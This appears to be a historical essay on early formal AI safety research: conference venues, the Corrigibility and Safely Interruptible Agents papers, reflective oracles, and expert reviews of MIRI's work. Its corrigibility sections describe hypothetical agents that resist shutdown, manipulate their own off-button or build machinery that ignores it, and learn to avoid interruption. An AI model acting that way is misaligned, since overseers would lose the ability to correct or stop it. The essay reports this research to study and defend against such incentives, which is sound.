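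The longest meeting was a 22-day colloquium on robust and beneficial AI, which MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute ran together in Berkeley in May and June 2016. More than 50 people from 25 institutions took part, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, but only about 15 were present on a typical day.

Much of the work never went through a conference. MIRI relied on technical reports and forum posts, and Less Wrong also carried news of the meetings. Someone posted the Future of Humanity Institute's call for papers for its 2012 conference there and asked readers to pass it on (*AGI impacts conference in Oxford in December* (2012)). This was an efficient way to reach people who already cared about AI risk, but it probably reached few others.

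### Where Hutter's group sent its papers

Hutter's group had a choice of venues because its members regularly got papers into established conferences. His bibliography has 87 entries from 2010 to 2016, each labeled with its project and often with the conference's acceptance rate. It omits papers his students wrote without him.

| Conference | Subject | Papers | Filed under safety | Acceptance rate |
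|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT | Learning theory | 14 | 0 | 42–59% |
| AGI | General intelligence | 8 | 3 | 34–57% |
| AAAI | All of AI | 3 | 0 | 26–27% |
| COLT | Learning theory | 2 | 0 | 15–48% |
| UAI | Reasoning under uncertainty | 2 | 0 | 31–34% |
| ACML | Machine learning | 2 | 0 | 31% in 2014 |
| IJCAI | All of AI | 1 | 0 | 29% |
| AISTATS | AI and statistics | 1 | 0 | 31% |
| ICML | Machine learning | 1 | 0 | Not given |
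| NIPS | Machine learning | 0 | 0 | Not given |

The other 53 entries are journal articles, book chapters, edited volumes, reports and papers at other meetings. Some cover subjects far from safety, such as data compression and recognizing cars in photographs.

All three safety papers appeared at the 2016 AGI conference in New York and are the first three papers in its proceedings. The one on self-modification won the Kurzweil Prize for best paper. One of the proceedings' editors, Bas Steunebrink, had criticized proofs about self-modification in his 2015 grant proposal.

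The second paper was about agents that tamper with their evidence. The third, by Jarryd Martin, Everitt and Hutter, was about death. The probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next perceptions can add up to less than one, because some of the programs it considers stop producing output. Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpreted the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying.

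A dead agent receives no further reward, which counts as zero. If rewards run from 0 to 1, death is the worst possible outcome, so the agent will try hard to survive. Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that they run from −1 to 0, makes death the best possible outcome, and the same agent will try to kill itself. In many reinforcement learning problems this subtraction would not change behaviour. Martin and his co-authors also proved that the longer the agent lives, the more confident it becomes that it will survive.

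A few weeks earlier, the group's paper on Thompson sampling, by Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter, won the award for best student paper at UAI. The organizers also picked it as one of 26 papers for a talk, out of 275 submissions. That summer, the group presented its learning theory at an established conference and its safety work at the AGI conference.

Three papers from a single meeting don't show that other conferences wouldn't take safety papers, and nothing in the bibliography indicates that anyone rejected them elsewhere. UAI accepted *Safely Interruptible Agents* that same year. In 2013, ALT had accepted a paper on knowledge-seeking agents, a subject Orseau had reached partly through the delusion box. Reviewers there could judge it as a paper about learning, whatever they thought of AGI, but a paper about whether an agent would want to rewrite its goals was harder to present that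 way.

### What the authors gained and lost

At the AGI conference, authors didn't have to persuade reviewers that general intelligence was worth discussing. Some of the theorists also co-edited the proceedings: Orseau in 2014, Potapov in 2015 and Everitt in 2017. Safety papers won prizes there in 2011 and 2016, although safety was a minority subject at a conference about building AGI.

The meetings also connected people who worked far apart. The 2012 programme in Oxford included papers by Hutter and his colleagues in Canberra, Orseau in Paris, Hibbard in Wisconsin and Potapov's group in Russia, as well as the hosts. Researchers who followed only the Canberra group's papers at ALT would have missed most of the others' work.

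The AGI conference had friendly reviewers, but from 2010 to 2015 it accepted a smaller share of its submissions than ALT, which accepted half. Acceptance rates are a poor guide to quality, though, because they depend on who submits. A conference that receives many weak papers can reject most of them and still publish worse work than one that accepts half.

The main drawback of publishing at the AGI conferences was the small readership. AAAI received 1,991 submissions in 2015, almost 28 times as many as that year's AGI conference. ML Anthology lists Hutter's papers from ALT, UAI and ICML but none of his eight from the AGI conferences. The conference's low standing also made a paper there less useful to the careers of students like Everitt and Leike, who would soon need jobs.

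The group began publishing its safety work at a wider range of venues in 2017. Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau, Hutter and Legg published a paper on corrupted rewards at IJCAI, which accepted 26% of submissions that year. A paper on when a robot should let a person switch it off still appeared at the AGI conference, in Melbourne.

The AGI conference held its 18th meeting in Reykjavik in August 2025. By then several of the largest technology companies were openly trying to build AGI, and researchers no longer needed a special conference to discuss it.

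## Three papers written across institutions

Three joint papers from 2015 and 2016 combined tools that different groups had developed separately. In *Corrigibility*, MIRI's researchers built on an idea from Stuart Armstrong at FHI. Armstrong then wrote a paper on interruptions with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. In the third paper, Jan Leike, who was finishing his doctorate in Canberra, used a MIRI invention to solve an old problem about agents like AIXI. *Corrigibility* appeared at an AAAI workshop and the other two papers at UAI, rather than at the AGI conferences.

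### What a correctable agent should do

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. The threat would not make the AI behave, because it could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong therefore looked for a way to make the AI indifferent.

Five years later, Soares and colleagues listed what they wanted from a corrigible agent:

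1. It tolerates people's attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It repairs safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves people's ability to correct it, even as it rewrites itself or builds other systems.

They rejected two obvious ways to get these properties. One was to make the agent uncertain about its utility function, as Dewey had proposed. Suppose the programmers tell the agent to maximize people's inner satisfaction, whatever that turns out to require, and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent might investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it would still resist anyone who tried to stop the drugging by turning it off.

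The other approach was to add penalties for deception and for blocking the button. An agent with a reason to deceive people would then look for a way to do so that the programmers' definition of deception did not cover. Soares and colleagues compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They wanted an agent that had no reason to resist instead.

### A correction of six

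*Corrigibility* simplifies the problem to a single button and three steps: the agent acts, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. The task is to combine the agent's normal utility function, *U*<sub>N</sub>, with another, *U*<sub>S</sub>, that favours shutting down.

Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 if nobody presses the button and 4 if somebody does. If it is sure somebody will press the button, it will give up almost 6 units of utility to prevent that. If shutdown were worth 12 instead, the agent might do harm on purpose so that someone would press the button.

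Utility indifference adds a correction to the utility of the shutdown case:

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[\,U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,U_S \mid \text{press};\, a\,]$$

Here *a* is the agent's first action. In the example the correction is 10 − 4 = 6, so the agent expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. Blocking the button would subtract 1, leaving it with 9.

The correction adds the same 6 to every action available after a press, so shutting down is still the best one. But a permanent bonus of 6 would not work, because if the agent won a lottery and expected 100 from carrying on, it would again have a reason to protect itself. The formula therefore gives each possible first action its own correction.

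Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it will not give up anything, however small, to make a press more or less likely. *Utility indifference*, an article on the technical explanation website Arbital, describes such a switch as the most basic form of value learning from observation, in which the agent has two possible goals and one observation determines which applies.

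### How the correction fails

The agent is also indifferent to things its designers want it to care about. Soares and colleagues imagined an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It can make the machines stop when someone presses the button, but this takes slightly more work. The table shows what happens if the extra work lowers the agent's utility by 0.1 and it would be disastrous for the machines to keep running after a press.

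| Software | Utility without a press | Utility after a press | Correction | Corrected utility after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines stop | 9.9 | 4 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| Machines keep running | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent saves the 0.1 and lets the machines run, because the correction fully compensates it for the disaster, however large. The agent will shut itself down, but it won't make any effort to ensure that anything it builds does the same.

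The correction also gives the agent an incentive to have its own button pressed when it would otherwise receive less. Suppose the agent will receive 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility without a press would be 10. The correction raises the utility with a press to 10 as well, so the agent expects 10 either way and builds the arm.

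The arm has no effect on the coin, but the agent behaves as if promising to press the button after bad news could prevent the bad news. An agent that could not reach the button might commit to doing damage whenever it was unlucky, so that people would press the button for it. It would also have a reason to stop people from shutting it down after good news.

Soares and colleagues thought they might fix the coin problem by basing the correction on what would have happened without a press, rather than on what the absence of a press indicates. The machinery problem looked harder because compensation is central to the method. An earlier version by Armstrong avoids this problem but makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

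Two of their requirements also conflicted. They wanted the agent to pursue its normal goal until someone pressed the button, but also to spend some effort on keeping the button effective, and they didn't know how much effort to ask for. "Shut down" was hard to define too. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it stopped every machine at once, but dismantling the site safely could keep parts of the agent running for days.

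They concluded that the problem was "wide open" and that a solution might have to abandon utility maximization. But they had proved only that the combinations of the two utility functions they tried failed, not that every combination must.

### What later researchers made of it

The paper's mathematics is simple. *A pedagogical guide to corrigibility*, a post on LessWrong, calls the notation clunky and explains that the results follow from maximizing expected utility, without any exotic assumptions about agents. This makes the mathematics less impressive, but it also makes the paper's warning more worrying, since a designer can't escape the problem by rejecting an unusual assumption.

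The paper gave researchers a small, exact problem, and decision theorists have since extended its theorems. A more recent approach gives safety goals strict priority over the agent's task instead of balancing the two. Its theorems show that this priority can hold despite small approximation errors, and that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent is still safe after being hacked, although its safety can be checked over a limited number of steps.

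### The robot that learned to stay indoors

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong took on a narrower problem. They assumed that the designers had chosen the right reward and asked how people could interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid or seek interruption.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it receives nothing. The average reward for going outside is therefore 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors and sort boxes, although its owners would rather it fetched boxes from outside. A robot that could disable its off switch might learn to do that instead. Deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's training data can also bias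 what it learns.

Armstrong had earlier suggested paying the agent a compensatory reward after an interruption. He and Orseau now left the rewards alone and changed the agent's actions. In their model, an interruption is a temporary switch to another policy, such as "stop moving", which the designers build into the agent. To the learning algorithm, it looks as if the agent had chosen those actions itself. The agent's actual behaviour is a mixture of two policies:

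$$\text{INT}(\pi)(a \mid h) = \theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + \left(1 - \theta_t I(h)\right)\pi(a \mid h)$$

The agent's own policy is π, and π<sup>INT</sup> is the policy that takes over. *I*(*h*) depends on the history *h* and is 1 if, for example, an operator has just sent the stop signal. θ<sub>t</sub> is the probability that the agent obeys the signal at time *t*. It has to start below 1, because an agent that always stops at the same place may never learn what is beyond it.

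Orseau and Armstrong called an agent safely interruptible if θ<sub>t</sub> can rise towards 1 while the agent still learns to act as if nobody would interrupt it again. More exactly, they compared the value of the agent's own policy with that of the best uninterrupted policy, starting both from the same interrupted history. The strong version of the definition requires the difference to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires only that its average over time shrink to zero. The definition must hold for any rule about when to interrupt and any policy that takes over.

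An agent that plans perfectly for a world with interruptions fails this test because it avoids the places where people interrupt it, so its designers need one that ignores some of the evidence about its own future.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Both keep a table of values, *Q*, with one entry for each action in each situation, and improve the entries through experience. After taking action *a* in situation *s*, receiving reward *r* and arriving in situation *s*′, each moves the entry for *a* towards a target:

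$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa:}\quad r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

Q-learning's target uses the best action available in the new situation, while Sarsa's uses the action the agent actually takes next. If an operator forces the robot to stop, Sarsa therefore counts stopping as part of the robot's normal behaviour.

Suppose the robot has just gone outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0. The operator stops it half the time, and γ is 0.9. Ignoring everything that happens later, the algorithms value the trip like this:

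| Algorithm | Next action it counts | Value of going outside | Compared with 0.6 for sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one | 0.9 | Goes outside |
| Sarsa | The one the robot took | 0.45 on average | Stays indoors |
| Safe Sarsa | One drawn from the robot's own policy | 0.9 | Goes outside |

Safe Sarsa is Orseau and Armstrong's corrected version of Sarsa. When the operator interrupts, the algorithm updates its table with an action that the robot's own policy might have chosen, instead of the one the operator imposed. They proved that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible in the strong sense, and that ordinary Sarsa isn't safely interruptible even in the weak sense.

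The proofs assume a finite number of situations, each of which the agent can reach from every other. They also assume that the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often, despite the interruptions. The proofs therefore don't cover a robot that can fall off a cliff and not get back up, although operators would most want a stop button to prevent accidents like this.

### An ideal agent with a button

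Orseau and Armstrong then turned to the much larger class of environments in universal AI, where a mistake may be permanent. AIXI was unsuitable because it may explore too little ever to learn the best behaviour, so they used an agent that Lattimore and Hutter had designed in 2011. This agent follows the best policy for the first world on a fixed list that fits its history. At random times it explores by acting randomly, for periods that grow longer over time.

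Under the original exploration schedule, the probability of obeying the signal could rise only as 1 − 1/log(log *t*), which is about 62% after a million steps (using natural logarithms). Orseau and Armstrong made the agent explore more often, so the probability could rise as 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1), or about 93% after a million steps. They proved that the modified agent is weakly safely interruptible in every computable world without randomness.

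To prove this, they showed that the agent has infinitely many uninterrupted exploration periods. If it is following the best policy for a wrong world, and the mistake matters, one of these periods will eventually expose the difference. The agent then discards that world and moves to the next one on its list.

They presented the result as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. It shows that resistance is not inevitable, but the button in the proof becomes reliable very slowly. At 93% reliability, the agent still has a 7% chance at each step of following its own policy while the operator is signalling. Reaching 99% on this schedule would take about 10<sup>43</sup> steps. Q-learning permits much faster schedules, including one that reaches 99% after 10,000 visits to a situation.

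The mechanism that obeys the signal is also part of the agent, and in this model the world can't damage the agent. A real robot might break its own receiver. It would have no reason to break it on purpose, but no reason to take care of it either, much as the agent in *Corrigibility* had no reason to build machines that stop.

Orseau and Armstrong also did not know whether all learning algorithms could be made safe so easily, especially those that adjust a policy directly instead of learning a table of values. They wrote that scheduled interruptions might need a completely different solution. A robot that has to stop every night at 2 a.m. should finish or secure its work beforehand, but a safely interruptible agent acts as if the interruption will never come.

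### From the red button to mentors

*Safely Interruptible Agents* attracted far more attention than most work by these groups. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, more than a hundred media articles mentioned it, and Hassabis and Legg pinned tweets about it. The institute was counting its own publicity, but wide coverage is plausible because journalists could easily explain a "big red button" for AI, a phrase from the abstract. MIRI, in *New paper: Safely interruptible agents* (2016), welcomed the paper as "a new angle of attack on the problem of corrigibility".

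The ideal agent's random exploration now looks like a serious weakness. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) point out that an agent guaranteed to learn the best behaviour in every possible world must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. Their agent, another variant of AIXI, leaves exploration to trusted mentors, who may be people or other AI systems.

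The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it initially believes that a large negative reward is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it expects familiar behaviour to bring more of them and avoids unfamiliar plans that might bring the large negative one. If its expected value falls below a threshold, a mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor, and that certain simple kinds of unprecedented event can occur only if a mentor causes them first.

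Orseau and Armstrong's operator must notice the danger and send a signal, whereas this agent hands over control when it loses confidence. The mentors must then know a safe action, but they don't need to recognize every possible catastrophe. The guarantee is only as good as the mentors, and it does not cover harmful events that take a long description to specify.

### Why AIXI cannot imagine another AIXI

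The third paper concerned agents that share a world with others like themselves. AIXI considers only the set of worlds that a program can reproduce, and no program can reproduce AIXI, so none of them contains a second AIXI. Enlarging this set doesn't help by itself, because an agent that plans perfectly over the larger set usually needs more computing power than anything in it.

Game theorists had faced the same difficulty. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game, learn about one another from experience and always choose what they expect to be best. They proved that such players end up close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. The result requires each player to give some probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others are really using.

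This condition is easy to meet in a very small world. Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and each believes the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to that belief is another strategy of the same kind, so both players' beliefs can be correct. This fails if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, because the best reply may no longer be among the strategies they consider. In 2009, Hutter listed finding a large set of strategies without this defect as an open problem.

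### An oracle that may toss a coin

MIRI had the missing tool, reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). In computing theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program could not answer by itself. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than *p*?", even about programs that consult the same oracle.

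Such questions seem to lead to a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether its own output is more likely to be 1 than 0, and then output the opposite of the oracle's prediction.

| The oracle's answer | The program's output | Is the answer correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes | Always 0 | No |
| Always no | Always 1 | No |
| Yes or no, by a fair coin toss | 1 half the time | Yes, since neither output is more likely |

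The oracle must answer correctly when the true probability is above or below *p*. If the true probability equals *p*, the oracle may answer at random, which removes the contradiction. Participants in MIRI's first workshop had used a similar way around Tarski's undefinability theorem in 2012. If a program might run forever without an output, the oracle also divides up the missing probability.

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein applied this oracle to universal AI. They considered all the environments that a program can produce with the oracle's help. An agent's weighted average over these environments is itself one of them. A program with the oracle can also produce the agent's best policy, so other agents' environments can contain it.

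The second step depends on using the oracle to compare two actions. Suppose the agent expects a value of 0.7 from one action and 0.4 from another. It constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.65 and asks the oracle whether that probability is more than a half. The answer is yes, so the agent takes the first action. If the actions are equally good, the probability is exactly a half and the oracle may answer at random. Fallenstein, Taylor and Nate Soares had stated in 2015 that such a policy exists, but had not proved it.

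Leike and colleagues also showed that a computer can approximate a reflective oracle. The computer lists all possible questions and tries rough answers to the first few. It checks them by running the programs for a limited time, and goes back if it finds a contradiction. At each stage it adds a question, runs the programs for longer and makes the answers more precise. The answers eventually settle, though nobody can tell when they have. Earlier work had proved that such an oracle exists but had not given a way to construct one.

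### Learning to play an equilibrium

If every agent knows the game and the others' policies, they can all play best replies to one another, which is a Nash equilibrium. Agents that have to learn the game as they play may fail to reach one. Leike and colleagues illustrated this with matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ.

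Suppose the first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two rounds in three. The first could win every round by always playing heads, and the second could win every round by playing the opposite of the first player's pattern. But each begins with a strong belief that any departure from its habit will lead to zero reward forever. So neither ever departs from its habit or discovers its mistake, even though both gave the truth some probability from the start.

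Thompson sampling solves this problem, because an agent that acts on randomly chosen hypotheses sometimes departs from its usual actions and learns what happens. Leike and colleagues combined the oracle with the Canberra group's recent result on Thompson sampling, and showed that agents using this method approach an equilibrium in any computable game, even if they begin without knowing that other players exist. The probability that an agent could gain more than any given small amount by changing its policy tends to zero. The proofs for games with several agents are in Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

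The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes or guarantee that the outcome will be good for anyone. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, permanent defection by both players is an equilibrium. The paper was useful for safety because it gave theorists a consistent model of several very intelligent agents reasoning about one another, which AIXI could not provide.

### Corrections and new uses in 2025

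The Future of Humanity Institute reported, slightly prematurely, that the paper resolved "a longstanding open problem in game theory". In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor (2025) found that the 2016 paper had not fully proved, or even correctly stated, a solution to the problem as Kalai and Lehrer posed it. Leike and Taylor had also co-written the 2016 paper.

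Kalai and Lehrer's players know the game and choose what they expect to be best, without Thompson sampling's extra exploration. According to the 2016 paper, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied immediately, and the players also had to know that the others reasoned in the same way. Wyeth and colleagues constructed the required set of strategies, supplied the missing proof and showed that the players did not need to know how the others reasoned. In matching pennies, players who know the rules and care mainly about the next round eventually show each side about half the time.

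Wyeth and colleagues also questioned whether the result applies to the real world, because it requires all the players to use the same oracle, which settles every tie consistently for everyone. They found this hard to justify for separate agents. It is more natural for a single agent that has to predict itself. They used the oracle to fill a gap in the theory of Self-AIXI, where the proof had assumed a set of policies that includes the agent's own without constructing one.

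Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) go further in that direction in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. The team, mostly from Google and again including Hutter, calls reflective oracles a "landmark" construction. Their agents predict their own actions along with the rest of the world, so they treat their own actions as evidence about what similar agents will do. Worlds that contain similar agents have shorter descriptions, so an agent that assigns simpler worlds higher probability already expects some similarity.

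Such an agent can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, because its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Meulemans and colleagues defend this reasoning, known as evidential decision theory, as rational for an agent that is part of its world. Soares and colleagues had noticed in 2015 that the agent with the coin and the mechanical arm seemed to reason the same way, and had considered it a fault.

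## Why mainstream machine learning paid little attention

Machine learning researchers who published mainly at mainstream conferences like NIPS and ICML made little use of this theory. Jan Leike, who had worked in both machine learning and long-term safety, said on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that the two communities had historically been "somewhat disjoined".

### How far the neglect went

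Citations by year would be the natural measure of attention, but the available data are poor. Riedel and Deibel built a public database of research on the safety of very advanced AI, with citation counts for almost every paper. Their software copied totals from Google Scholar without dates, so the database doesn't show whether people cited a 2011 paper at once or only from 2018. They aimed for complete coverage only from 2016 onwards. They warn that citations show at best how much people discuss a paper, and that papers related to near-term subjects such as self-driving cars can dominate the counts because more people read them.

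The database shows that the field remained small. Riedel and Deibel found 92 technical safety papers for 2019 from all organizations, excluding blog posts. AAAI alone had received more than 20 times as many submissions in 2015.

Other studies of the literature cover later or broader work. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, maps groups of papers linked by citations in robustness, interpretability and learning rewards from people. The theory of ideal agents is not among these areas, though CSET didn't intend its list to be complete. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts safety articles by country, with American authors on 30% of them, but it doesn't show who read Ring and Orseau.

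A computer scientist who reviewed one of MIRI's papers on logical uncertainty in 2016 knew of nobody else doing research quite like it. The funder that commissioned the review had trouble finding anyone qualified to assess another of MIRI's papers.

### A full hall in Beijing

The subject could attract an audience. In August 2013 Stuart Russell chaired a panel on the future of AI at IJCAI, which the Future of Humanity Institute called the main international gathering of AI researchers. In his slides, titled *The Future of AI*, Russell quoted I. J. Good's remark that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He added that success would be the biggest event in human history "and perhaps the last", and asked whether researchers could affect the outcome and what they should do now.

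The panellists were Henry Kautz, a former president of AAAI; Joanna Bryson, who had written about the ethics of robots since 1996; Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute; and Sebastian Thrun, who had developed Google's driverless car. Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, recalled that several panellists wondered if anyone would come, since it was Friday afternoon and no contributed talks remained. The hall was full, more so than for many of the plenary sessions.

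The panellists argued for about 45 minutes. One doubted that humanity as a whole ever faces destruction, since past disasters had wiped out only particular groups. Bryson replied, "Groups are getting bigger." As Bryson remembered it, Russell wanted AI researchers to organize themselves as biologists had over biological weapons, and to do better than the physicists had. Thrun was extremely optimistic. Bryson advised against building human-like machines that care about their social status.

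So at least some mainstream AI researchers were willing to think about the subject. But IJCAI covers all of AI, and some of the audience may have come for the famous speakers. Bryson, who admitted that she was already forgetting details, recorded no discussion of AIXI or any theorem. People could be curious about the danger and still see no reason to read the formal papers.

### What experts thought when they read the papers

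In 2016 some machine learning researchers read the papers because Open Philanthropy was considering its first grant to MIRI and wanted expert opinions. Open Philanthropy reviewed five recent results, four on logical uncertainty and one on how a system can reason about systems like itself. MIRI had picked these results as among its best, though Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff.

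The four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and the machine learning researcher Christopher Olah. Two of them read each of the four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda in all. The advisers and Open Philanthropy's staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

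The advisers judged the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive" overall. They compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and thought a supervised student would have achieved substantially more. They generally doubted that solving the Agent Foundations problems would be crucial for safety, although some thought it could help. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

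Nate Soares sent Open Philanthropy his predictions in advance and published them with his reply in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). The table compares his predictions for the outside reviewers with what happened.

| Subject of the paper | Chance of "good" | Chance of "meh" | Chance of "bad" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities that respect logic | 20% | 60% | 20% | Lukewarm |
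| Learning from results that arrive late | 8% | 57% | 35% | Mostly negative |
| Best estimates for fast algorithms | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| Proof software that reasons about itself | 10% | 65% | 25% | Very positive |

Soares was right about the general reception, but he gave the most successful paper, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, only a 10% chance of a good review. HOL is a logic that some proof-checking software uses. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that automatically proves, inside HOL, that certain conclusions proved in a copy of HOL are true. The copy's assumptions about how large sets can be must be slightly weaker than the original's. A copy can contain another copy, and so on to any chosen depth, so the program implements Fallenstein's earlier idea of trust that counts down by one.

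In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and called the paper exceptionally well written. The reviewer's main reservation was that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on an actual self-updating program.

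The paper on delayed feedback got the worst reviews. It is about how a program can learn to predict computations when it may have to wait longer and longer to find out whether its predictions were right. One reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. Another thought an expert might need a couple of weeks, but also found gaps in the proofs. Soares, who had earlier written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect, conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

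Soares had expected most reviewers to find the mathematics correct but perhaps not difficult, and to be unsure what problem it solved. He based this on reviews MIRI had already received from IJCAI. Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI expected an unenthusiastic reception whether or not it had made real progress. The reviews are therefore weaker evidence against MIRI than they seem, but Soares's prediction isn't evidence for MIRI either, because a shallow paper and a deep but badly explained one could get the same response.

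His more specific defence was that the reviewers had judged two papers separately when the interest lay in combining them. One gives a method for assigning probabilities that respect logic, so the probabilities of two statements that can't both be true never add up to more than one. The other gives one for learning from patterns, such as how often each digit occurs in π. The simplest methods for these two tasks proved incompatible, and trying to reconcile them led to *Logical Induction*. Soares had also proposed the grain of truth paper, and put its chance of a good outside review at over 40%, but it wasn't one of the five.

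Events the next year partly supported his view. A leading machine learning researcher who was interested in safety reviewed *Logical Induction*, and the review helped MIRI win a larger grant. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's research. It became more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable, but on balance its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical.

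### Algorithms that nobody could run

Several of the 2016 reviewers complained that the algorithms were useless in practice. The algorithm for assigning probabilities that respect logic needs doubly exponential time, roughly 2 to the power 2<sup>n</sup>. That is about 4 billion steps for *n* = 5, and for *n* = 10 the number of steps has 309 digits. A reviewer of the paper on late results found it almost "self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power in order to study reasoners that lack it. Soares replied that MIRI was starting from ideals like Solomonoff's, which no computer can run, and working towards computable methods, so even a very slow algorithm was progress.

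One of Open Philanthropy's advisers objected instead that the guarantees describe only what happens eventually. A program could assign complete certainty to an unproved statement today and still satisfy the definition if it would correct itself after enough further computation. Conversely, a program might miss many patterns and still be safe, as long as it estimated its own uncertainty accurately.

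The adviser gave double Q-learning as an example of better research. Ordinary Q-learning tends to overestimate how good actions are because it takes the highest of several uncertain estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. At least one estimate is +1 in three cases out of four, so the highest estimate averages 0.5. Double Q-learning keeps two independent sets of estimates and uses one set to pick an action and the other to estimate its value. The average is then 0, the correct value. Researchers had found a specific flaw in a popular algorithm, fixed it and measured better performance.

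The reviewers seem to have wanted some consequence for a system they could imagine building, which is easiest to provide with an experiment but can also come from a proof. A lack of experiments can't be the whole explanation, because learning theorists regularly publish proofs without any. Hutter's group published such papers at ALT and COLT, including some about agents that no computer can run. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* came with working software, but the advisers still doubted that it mattered for safety. One of them expected future AI to rely mostly on rules of thumb and use logic only when convenient.

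### Deep learning and Leike's change of method

Deep neural networks began to outperform other methods in 2012, and most of machine learning soon adopted them. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden (2023) contrasts the largely theoretical safety work before 2014 with the growing empirical work afterwards. Leike had chosen AIXI for his doctorate as something "more timeless" than any particular method, but he turned to empirical work after DeepMind's Atari program and AlphaGo convinced him that deep reinforcement learning was promising.

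Leike had trained in theory, but deep reinforcement learning had very little theory for him to extend. He wanted results on how much training data a network of a given size needs, or whether its training will converge at all. According to him, the little existing theory suggested the approach shouldn't really work. The known guarantees were for programs that keep a separate table entry for every situation. A neural network uses the same adjustable numbers to make estimates for many situations, so changing one estimate changes others.

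A standard textbook example shows that this can fail badly with only two situations. A program estimates the value of the first as *w* and the second as 2*w*, where *w* is a number it adjusts. There are no rewards, so the correct value of *w* is 0. The program is trained only on the step from the first situation to the second, with a discount factor of 0.9. Its target for the first situation is 0.9 × 2*w* = 1.8*w*, which is further from zero than its current estimate. If it moves a tenth of the way to the target each time, it multiplies *w* by 1.08. Starting from 1, *w* reaches about 2,200 after a hundred steps. If the two values were stored separately in a table, raising one would not raise the other.

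Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible when it uses a table. DeepMind's Atari program used a form of Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table, so the proof didn't apply to it.

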